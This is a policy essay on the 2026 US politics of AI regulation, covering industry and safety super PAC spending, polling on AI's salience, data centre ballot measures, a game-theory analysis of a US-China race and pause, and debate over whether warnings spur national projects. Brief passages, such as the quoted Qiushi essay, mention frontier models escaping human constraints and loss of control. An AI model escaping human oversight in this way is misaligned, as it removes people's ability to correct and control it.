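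Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First. It supports candidates who want stricter oversight and defends state AI laws unless Congress passes adequate federal safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. The company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million by September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs.

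Published totals for the two sides differ widely, mainly because they count different things. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports the money raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports each network's total election spending. Gage counts only independent expenditures, which pay for advertisements and other direct efforts to elect or defeat a candidate. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile of the industry network, covers both its income and its independent expenditures.

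| What the figure counts | Industry side | Stricter regulation side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money promised | $140 million to Leading the Future | No comparable figure | NDTV Profit |
| Money raised | $80.8 million by Leading the Future's super PACs | $80 million by Public First Action | Citation Needed; Scripps News |
| All election spending | At least $54 million by Leading the Future | Over $63 million by Public First, on its own figures | NDTV Profit |
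| Independent expenditures | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including groups outside Public First | Gage |

Even similar counts produce different totals. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's independent expenditures at $37.3 million, well above Gage's figure for the whole industry side. Part of the gap comes from one Senate race in South Carolina, where Gage's source records $3.2 million and Citation Needed records $5.2 million. Scripps News also credits Leading the Future with $125 million, more than the receipts Citation Needed lists. The safest conclusion is that the side favouring regulation spent at least as much as the industry network. Neither side spent nearly as much as Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections.

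Olson's theory explains the industry's network better than it explains the opposing network, which advocates stricter rules. The advocates matched the industry's spending, but largely with money from within the industry. Anthropic gave half of Public First Action's $80 million. It already follows a safety policy, so a law requiring one would place little extra burden on it. Its donations could reflect self-interest, its leaders' sincere fear of the technology, or both.

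This dependence on one company limits what the money is likely to support. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Public First campaigns for oversight rather than a halt. Neither of the two large networks campaigned for a pause or a ban. The nearest exception is Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that backed Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Senate candidate who wants to ban superintelligence. According to Gage, its money came from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. The unions' role fits Olson's argument that large groups usually lobby through organisations that people have already joined for some other reason.

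### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of the network's first candidate advertisements, which appeared in late 2025, attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI at state level. Bores replied that a "handful of AI billionaires" were angry because he had stood up to them.

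Think Big spent $8.3 million against Bores, while a Public First committee spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Other groups that favour AI safety rules brought the total spent for him to $19 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Lasher won by 39% to 35% on 23 June.

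The result does not show that AI money can defeat a supporter of regulation. AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, and even with Bloomberg's $10 million added to the other side, the totals were almost equal. Bores lost by four points to a favourite with powerful local backing, and might have lost even if AI groups had not attacked him. The voters did not reject AI regulation either, since Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda and told the companies in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

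The campaign may still have affected other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. A state legislator considering a frontier AI bill now knows that the industry may spend $8 million to end their career, but has also seen a safety group spend nearly twice that in support. Two other sponsors of prominent state AI legislation, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

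The attack also lost Leading the Future some support. After the primary, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Industry spending had also made AI a more visible issue, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), which is awkward for the network because it usually prefers to talk about other issues.

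### What the spending achieved

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won in November, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not mean the industry was more persuasive. Voters often did not know that AI was the reason for the advertisements they saw. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described the industry's plan, copied from the cryptocurrency industry, to campaign on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity. Curi found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) that the main advertisements on both sides largely avoided AI.

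The industry network did badly in competitive races. Gage lists three general election races in which the network backed a Republican who lost. In the most surprising, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. But Public First's results also followed party lines, with its Democrats generally winning and its Republicans mostly losing. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten general election candidates between them, and all ten lost. Most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

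The March primaries in Illinois are better evidence of the money's limits. AI and cryptocurrency companies promoted Democrats who they believed would regulate them lightly, but Fortune (2026) reported that those candidates often lost. Competition between the two parties could not have caused the defeats, since all the candidates were Democrats.

Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who benefited most from the network, called for federal guardrails. Such statements commit politicians to very little, though, and McAdams could still oppose any particular bill.

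The industry may get more for its money once Congress meets, because 41 senators or a single committee chair can be enough to stop a bill. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, hinted at this after the election when he said AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. So if both sides have the same amount to spend, the side that prefers no law has the advantage.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks lawmakers will fear voters more than industry advertisements. That depends on whether voters care about AI and what they want done about it.

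### Support for rules, and for a pause

In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. This agreement was not confined to one party's supporters. But the question was easy to agree with, because it combined AI safety with data security, did not name any rule, and did not say how much slower development would be. Someone who only wanted better protection for medical records could agree with it, as could someone who wanted to ban superintelligence.

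A later CNBC survey asked much more directly about restraint. According to a UA.News summary from the autumn of 2026, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. This is the most useful polling result for advocates of a pause, because clearly more voters supported an actual restriction than opposed it. However, support was 28 points lower than in the Gallup poll, and CNBC did not ask about a permanent ban. People answering a survey also do not have to consider what they might lose, such as new medicines or an advantage over China, which opponents would certainly raise during a debate on a bill.

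In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, but that doesn't mean they chose a candidate because of it.

### How much AI mattered to voters

In the same NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Advocates of regulation have emphasised this figure. More voters cited other issues. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) cites exit polls in which 74% called the war in Iran a crucial or major factor. In a separate Associated Press survey, more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same about the cost of living.

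AI looks much less important when voters have to choose between issues. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposes heavy regulation, cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% of respondents named AI and data centres as the most important issue. Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters for their first and second choices.

| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI | Comparison |
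|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much AI and data centres affected the vote | 56% crucial or major | 74% for the Iran war in exit polls |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | The two most important issues | 4% | 46% for the cost of living |
| New York Times and Siena, October 2026 | The single most important issue | Under 1% | No figure given |
| Gallup, autumn 2026 | The importance of 11 issues | 10th | Ahead of only climate change |
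| Blue Rose Research, by June 2026 | The importance of 39 issues | 29th | Largest rise of any issue |

These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. The 56% who considered AI a major factor probably included many people whose main concern was prices or the president. The NBC and New York Times polls also both combined AI with data centres, so neither shows how many voters were thinking about dangerous models.

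Political scientists call the weight that an issue carries with voters its salience. A lawmaker can safely ignore public opinion on an issue with low salience, because hardly anyone votes on it. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 policy questions over two decades and found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while organised interests had a substantial one. Lobbyists tend to do well on bills that get little public attention, such as a detailed bill on auditors' licences. Even 80% public support may therefore help the bill's supporters less than they expect.

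Congressional staff had noticed that AI mattered little to voters. In the spring of 2026, only 6% of senior aides placed AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most in the midterms, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). But AI ranked 29th among voters' concerns and was rising faster than any other issue, so it could be near the top in a few years.

### Prices, the president and power bills

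Most of the evidence about why Democrats won points to causes other than AI. According to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, the Associated Press survey found that inflation hurt Republicans everywhere and that about two-thirds of voters thought Trump had the wrong priorities. CBS News called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". The polls do not support the view of an investment analyst who told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI than on the president.

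AI may have added to the Democrats' margin in the midterms. A national survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 found that opponents of data centres favoured the local Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, reports that the association remained after they allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This does not show that opposition to data centres changed anyone's vote, because some people who already preferred a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

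The researchers also asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed a data centre nearby. The most common reason was the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%). Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% complained about higher utility bills. Few of these opponents, then, were asking for slower AI development. Many would presumably have objected to a large factory that used as much water and electricity.

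Successful candidates often campaigned on these local complaints. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won. Environmental campaigners told Nazzaro and Frazin that Husted had lost votes by supporting tax breaks for developers. Brown can satisfy voters who disliked those tax breaks by voting to end them, without supporting any limit on frontier models.

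If enough lawmakers come to believe that siding with AI companies loses elections, they may support stronger rules, even though the election's exit polls show that most voters had other concerns. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Representative Greg Casar calling the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Casar already wanted to ban superintelligence, so the comment may reflect hope as much as analysis.

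### Counting the votes on data centres

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, a small city in North Dakota, where voters rejected additional review of large industrial projects.

News reports gave several other totals. Chen's *Election results 2026* reported 46 victories for limits out of 47 decisions, using figures from the elections website Ballotpedia for the whole of 2026. The 47 decisions are the 41 measures in November plus six earlier votes, mentioned in Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*, which all favoured limits. Ballotpedia listed at least 50 measures for the year, and the remaining few had yet to be decided when it published its count.

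Communities that voted on limits to data centres almost always approved them, whichever count is used. The election-night figure of 33 was incomplete. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explains that 33 of 45 listed measures had passed by early Wednesday, with another six expected to pass. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* later reported 44 restrictive measures approved and one rejected, also a total of 45. The trackers probably disagreed about whether a few measures, such as broader zoning rules, were about data centres.

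Around half of these places were in Ohio, and places where people have organised to put a data centre on the ballot probably contain more opponents than most, so they are not a random sample of American towns. But polls suggest that opposition is also common elsewhere. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The measures also varied in strength. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, voted by more than three to one for bans, though Urbana exempted certain smaller facilities. Many other measures capped electricity use, often at 25 megawatts, or paused construction for a period such as 180 days. Some only gave residents a say over future projects, and a few were advisory.

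### Why blocking a data centre does not restrain a developer

A company that cannot build a data centre in one town can still train any model on computers it already has or builds elsewhere. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that analysts expect some projects to move to other states, and the Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. This could benefit companies that already own large facilities, including some of the biggest AI developers.

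The 25-megawatt limit shows how indirect the effect can be. The larger training run described earlier, of 2 × 10^26 operations, needs about 139 million chip-hours. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 25-megawatt facility can run about 18,000 chips. The run would then take

139 million ÷ 18,000 ≈ 7,700 hours, or nearly 11 months.

A 100-megawatt facility could finish the training run in less than three months. The limit would therefore slow the run considerably for a company with only one site, but would not prevent it. A company with several sites could divide the work between them. Nobody would have to test the finished model, and the company could release it however dangerous it was.

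A data centre limit is also poorly targeted as a safety rule, because it applies equally to a building used to train a frontier model and one used to run a customer service chatbot. The limit will restrain developers less each year if they keep finding ways to train powerful models with less electricity.

Local opposition to data centres could still slow frontier AI if it spread far enough. By one estimate, community resistance stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. A moratorium in Texas would matter more than one in any town, because the state accounts for about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised one. A shortage of computing power would raise the price of large training runs and might delay some of them. But the slowdown would end when construction resumed, whether or not anyone had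 solved alignment by then.

Data centres also give politicians an easier way to respond to public anger. Members of Congress who vote to make technology companies pay for their own electricity can tell constituents that they have stood up to the AI industry. Campaigners for restraint can welcome voters angry about electricity bills as allies, but may lose them once the bills stop rising.

### Which warnings move the public

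Public support for restraint might be stronger if people who worry about local harms also worried about losing control of AI. Public opinion research suggests that advocates will struggle to persuade them, at least by opening with the risk of extinction.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British research group, published in March 2026. It assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On a combined index, environmental harm was the most effective subject and scored 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. These scores are relative, not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

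*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction often fail to move people. People avoid thinking about death, they find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and they see little connection between the warning and their own lives. The third reason fits the politics of data centres well. A proposed data centre has a specific location, and its opponents can attend the meeting that decides on it and usually learn the result within months, while people who fear superintelligence have no local meeting to attend.

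The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. It reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although experts were warning about it more often. People may have become used to chatbots that seemed harmless, or found nearer problems to worry about, so the fall does not prove that the warnings backfired. The survey also came before the OpenAI breach of July 2026 and the public warnings from AI company staff that autumn, which could have reversed the trend.

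In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the complaint, made by some advocates of work on nearer harms, that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as discrimination and fraud. A campaign can therefore raise both subjects without one distracting from the other, although the experiments measured concern rather than willingness to act.

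These findings are less discouraging for private briefings than for public campaigns. ControlAI's staff had 45 minutes to explain to British parliamentarians why they should worry about extinction. A campaigner who wants thousands of people to write letters has much less time with each of them. Jobs and children are probably better subjects for such a campaign, but the letters may then produce laws about those subjects rather than extinction risk. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether those who first joined a campaign over a chatbot or a data centre later supported limits on frontier models.

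## Could warning a government about AI make it race instead of slow down?

Many lawmakers who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose a slowdown at home, because they expect China to carry on and take the lead. Campaigners' warnings could also encourage a race, because an official who hears that AI could overpower humanity might conclude that their country should build it first.

### The race as a game

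The objection about China is easiest to examine as a game. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or pause. A country gets 5 points for leading alone, 3 if both pause, 2 if both run a costly race with no clear winner, and 0 if it falls behind. The numbers are illustrative. In each cell, the American result comes first.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
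| United States races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 5 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, applies the term to the race between AI companies. Individual engineers can reason the same way. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his specialist skills within about a year. Liu wrote that if he delayed his company's training, other companies' models would end his career anyway.

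The table leaves out the danger that advocates of restraint care about most. Suppose that any race, by one country or both, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both countries with −20 points. A country that races alone can then expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives a different table.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
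| United States pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| United States races | 2.5, −2 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Each country now does best by matching the other's choice to pause or race. Fear that the other side will cheat keeps the race going. With these numbers, a country should pause only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too.

The change comes at a fairly low risk. If *p* is the chance of disaster, a lone racer can expect 5 − 25*p* points, which is less than the 3 points from a joint pause once *p* exceeds 8%. If a disaster means losing 200 points instead of 20, the threshold falls to about 1%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to The Standard. A president who considers the danger a hoax would put *p* near zero and still be playing the first game, in which racing is always the better choice. If China's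 leaders knew this, they would expect the United States to race, and their best reply in the second table would be to race too. An advocate who persuades only one of the two governments may therefore change very little.

Pausing while a rival races can make sense, but only if each extra racer adds a lot of danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% when the United States and its rival both race, and 10% when only one does. The United States can then expect −2 points if it pauses alone and −2.4 if it joins the race, so pausing is slightly better.

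Verification can help even in the first game, where nobody fears a disaster. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability *v*, early enough for the other country to resume work and make the contest even again. A country that cheats can then expect 2*v* + 5(1 − *v*) points, which is less than the 3 points it would get by keeping the agreement if *v* exceeds two-thirds. Catching cheats early enough is the hard part. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI point out that countries can probably see each other's projects fairly well while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

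A large lead also makes a pause less risky. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If China did not speed up, a six-month pause would use up at most half of that lead. Suppose the leading country gets 4 points for racing and 3 for pausing for six months, and that racing carries the same 10% risk of disaster. Racing is then worth 1.6 points, and pausing is worth more if researchers can use the time to cut the risk to about 6%.

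Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the American lead, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He has a point about China's incentives, since a country that is behind gains from an American pause and loses from an agreement that keeps it behind. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that Chinese researchers think they trail American developers by months or more, and that the people who build and regulate China's leading models do not intend to slow down while America improves its own. If the gap is a few months, a six-month American pause could erase it.

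### Laws that could answer the objection

Congress could pass a pause that starts only when the president certifies that China has accepted the same limits and that inspectors can check them. Such a law would rule out the outcome critics fear, in which the United States pauses alone. In the first table, both countries would get 3 points or both would get 2, so a lawmaker whose only concern was China would have no reason to oppose it. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, would start a U.S. pause without waiting for China.

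A conditional law restrains nobody until the other country acts, and each country can wait for the other indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations adopted in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. A president who disliked restraint could also refuse to certify that the other country had acted. Even a willing president would have to decide what counts as "the same limits" when one country's developers are private companies and the other country's developers answer to a ruling party.

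Congress could instead start the pause at once and let it lapse after six months unless China joined. This would suit a country with a long lead. Unlike a purely conditional law, it would also protect people during those six months. But China could wait for the pause to end.

Congress could also order the president to seek an agreement and report on progress. ControlAI's Canadian supporters want their government to pursue similar negotiations. In the United States, however, the president conducts foreign policy, so Congress cannot make a reluctant president bargain seriously. A treaty would then need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, the same share the Senate needs to override a veto.

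The most useful part of such a mandate might be the preparation it funded. Barnett and Scher propose that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. It would include ways to monitor computing power and enforce limits, which go far beyond the shutdown controls in Lieu's bill. They think people who disagree about a halt should still agree that humanity should be able to carry one out. That may be too hopeful, because a government that can stop any large training run has great power over an industry, and opponents of a halt may suspect that officials would use it.

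Chip export controls are the one answer the United States already uses. They restrain China rather than American developers, so they lengthen the lead that an American pause would use up. Mint calls them one big reason American developers are ahead. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

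Controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, while they tried to build their own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thought they were probably many years behind. The controls also make diplomacy harder. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* lists the new restrictions among the threats to the improvement in relations.

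Chip controls make it safer for the United States to pause alone, but they may make China less willing to pause with it. They also do nothing for safety if American developers use the extra time to go faster. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to stay at the frontier, which suggests that the administration does not plan to use the American lead to proceed more cautiously.

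### When officials hear about the power first

The game assumes that both governments understand the stakes. If they do not, they may learn from a warning that AI is powerful before they learn that it is dangerous.

Governments have usually tried to control technologies that could change the balance of power, including nuclear weapons, missiles and, with less success, cryptography. An AI system that could invent new weapons faster than people can would interest them at least as much. National security officials would probably notice its potential before most elected politicians, because judging rivals' power is their job. They could act without nationalising any company, first by asking developers for informal updates and later by using laws on the export of military technology. The June 2026 order against Anthropic has already borne out part of this forecast.

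It is unclear whether advocates should welcome government control of advanced AI. If governments kept the most advanced AI in a few hands, fewer developers could lose control of it and fewer criminals could misuse it. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar motives when they worked together to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. But government control could also concentrate power dangerously and turn competition between companies into a more hostile contest between states. Advocates therefore take a risk when they tell officials how powerful AI will become, and the decision to do so is separate from the decision to tell them how dangerous it is.

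Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, was more pessimistic. In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, he argued that intelligence agencies would hear points about capabilities "ten times louder" (a rhetorical figure) than points about danger. His example was an advocacy group's web page that said people would probably use AI to hack almost everything and bring about the collapse of society. Samin feared that the page would encourage investment in AI for cyberattacks, and the group made changes after he complained.

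Samin was mainly concerned about campaigns that leave out extinction. A government that hears only about AI-assisted hacking or bioweapons has good reason to keep AI away from criminals, but no reason to stop its own agencies from building it. Only the prospect that nobody could control the system gives a government a reason to hold back too. Samin also feared that laws against lesser harms would make later laws harder to pass. Companies might solve the problem a law addressed, such as users tricking a model into giving dangerous advice, and keep building more powerful systems. Legislators who had promised to let AI develop once that problem was solved would then have to explain why they still wanted to restrict it.

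Readers of the essay disagreed. One thought even flawed rules would help establish AI as an industry that needs oversight, and gave a numerical example. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will advance slowly enough for modest rules to work half the time, and that they are useless otherwise. Modest rules then have a 40% chance of success. A strategy with a 5% chance of success in either case would be a worse bet, even though only that strategy could work if AI advanced faster. The comparison depends entirely on those guesses, and Samin would have given modest rules a much lower chance of success.

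Samin later partly changed his mind. After talking to people who work on policy, he accepted that a campaigner might start with other risks and then move on to extinction. But people in Washington also told him that some of the harm he had predicted from careless advocacy had already happened. In a second note, he wrote that his views had changed further and that the essay was still useful but no longer fully represented them. The essay is better read as a description of how advocacy can go wrong than as a case against advocacy.

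Campaigners have reason to be frank about the dangers of superintelligence, because a minister who hears only that AI will transform warfare can use that claim to justify a national project. ControlAI's British statement makes no exception for superintelligent systems that Britain or its allies might build, so a minister who accepts it cannot easily use it that way.

### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher describe four ways in which countries might respond to advanced AI:

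- **A coordinated halt.** Countries build the Off Switch and eventually use it, perhaps for decades, until researchers can justify going on.
- **A US national project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control development everywhere.
- **Light regulation.** Private companies continue with little interference, much as they did when Barnett and Scher were writing.
- **Mutual sabotage.** Countries hold back because each threatens to damage the others' projects, for instance by cyberattack.

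They rate four dangers in each case. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, as they might under a worldwide authoritarian regime.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

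Barnett and Scher do not expect light regulation to last, because governments will become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. If they are right, campaigners who stay silent will not keep governments out and will leave others to tell them what AI is for. Once officials decide that AI matters to national security, they have a reason to build the means for a halt if they think any country could lose control of it. If they think only that a rival might get it first, a national project looks more attractive.

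If a warning backfired and moved a government from light regulation to a national project, the ratings imply that the risk of losing control would stay "high", the risks of war and lock-in would rise, and the risk of misuse would fall. But these ratings are the judgements of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, who strongly favour a halt. Critics who think alignment is easier would rate the national project as less risky. The scale also has only three steps, so one "high" could be much worse than another.

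Mutual sabotage is the least stable of the four futures. It requires security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for rival states to watch and damage the project. A country might also respond to sabotage with force. But mutual sabotage would slow development without a treaty, so it may be more likely than a halt if the two governments continue to distrust each other.

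### The response in Washington

To show that warnings cause racing, we would need to find a government that sped up AI development because of a warning, not just one that heard it and carried on as before. Events in Washington in the autumn of 2026 provide some evidence of this, but not much.

On 4 October, three weeks after the AI executives called for a slower pace, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

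A government can also adopt the language of a warning and leave out the danger, and "superintelligence" is a clear example. Campaigners use the word for a technology they want to ban. Trump adopted it as praise, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.

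The task force itself is weaker evidence for the worry than its name. It will report on AI, not build it. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it has 120 days to cover risks, opportunities and the federal government's role, which puts the deadline at the start of February 2027. The task force followed a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted internal controls, outside audits and regular talks about safety. Trump wanted to beat China long before the September warnings, so the warnings cannot explain that aim. They may help explain why the intelligence chief is now in charge, though the intelligence agencies were already seeking a larger role in testing models because of the danger of cyberattacks.

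Proposals for a government crash programme predate the warnings of 2026. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed one in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Operation Warp Speed was the partnership that sped up the production of COVID-19 vaccines. Laye wanted the government to set goals, fund ambitious research, coordinate computing power and protect developers from spies. He was certain this could produce, within a year, an AI system able to compress ten years of AI research into one.

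Laye's article supports the first half of the worry. He started from forecasts that AI would soon match people at most mental work, and concluded that the government should help it arrive sooner. But his reasons were competition with China and AI companies' weak security, not anything safety campaigners had said. He also described a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts were sceptical that the government could run a new Manhattan Project, because the necessary talent works for private companies.

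The administration's response to Mythos in the spring was not simply to race, which is evidence against the worry. After being shown a powerful weapon, some officials turned to tests and controls, though largely out of concern about foreign access rather than because the safety argument had persuaded them.

### The talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In November, Bessent said a wider dialogue on AI had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement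 from the talks includes the agreement.

These results count against the strongest version of the worry. The two governments heard months of alarming news about AI and talked to each other more. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump had called the danger a hoax in September, although a heavy election defeat between the two statements may also help explain the change.

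But neither country agreed to train its models more slowly. The military agreement governs how armed forces use AI, and it resembles the second table because a war that a machine started by mistake would hurt both sides. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Trump's view of that competition hardly changed. In September he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Tribune's *AI debate over humanity's future*. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he repeated the line with "SI" in place of "AI". Between the two summits, his defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

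The talks therefore show that two governments can cooperate while racing. That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of accidental war, but less useful to advocates of a pause, who need the governments to cooperate on pausing the race itself.

### How the message sounds in Beijing

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

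An official journal clearly acknowledged AI's danger as well as its power. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The language may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

However, Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down. Qing Yuan asks for firm safety limits and human control of AI, but also for room to innovate, condemns repeated rounds of export controls, and recommends that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A pause on frontier development would come very late in that sequence. The essay is evidence against the claim that governments hear only about power, but it gives little reason to hope that a government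 that understands the danger will stop.

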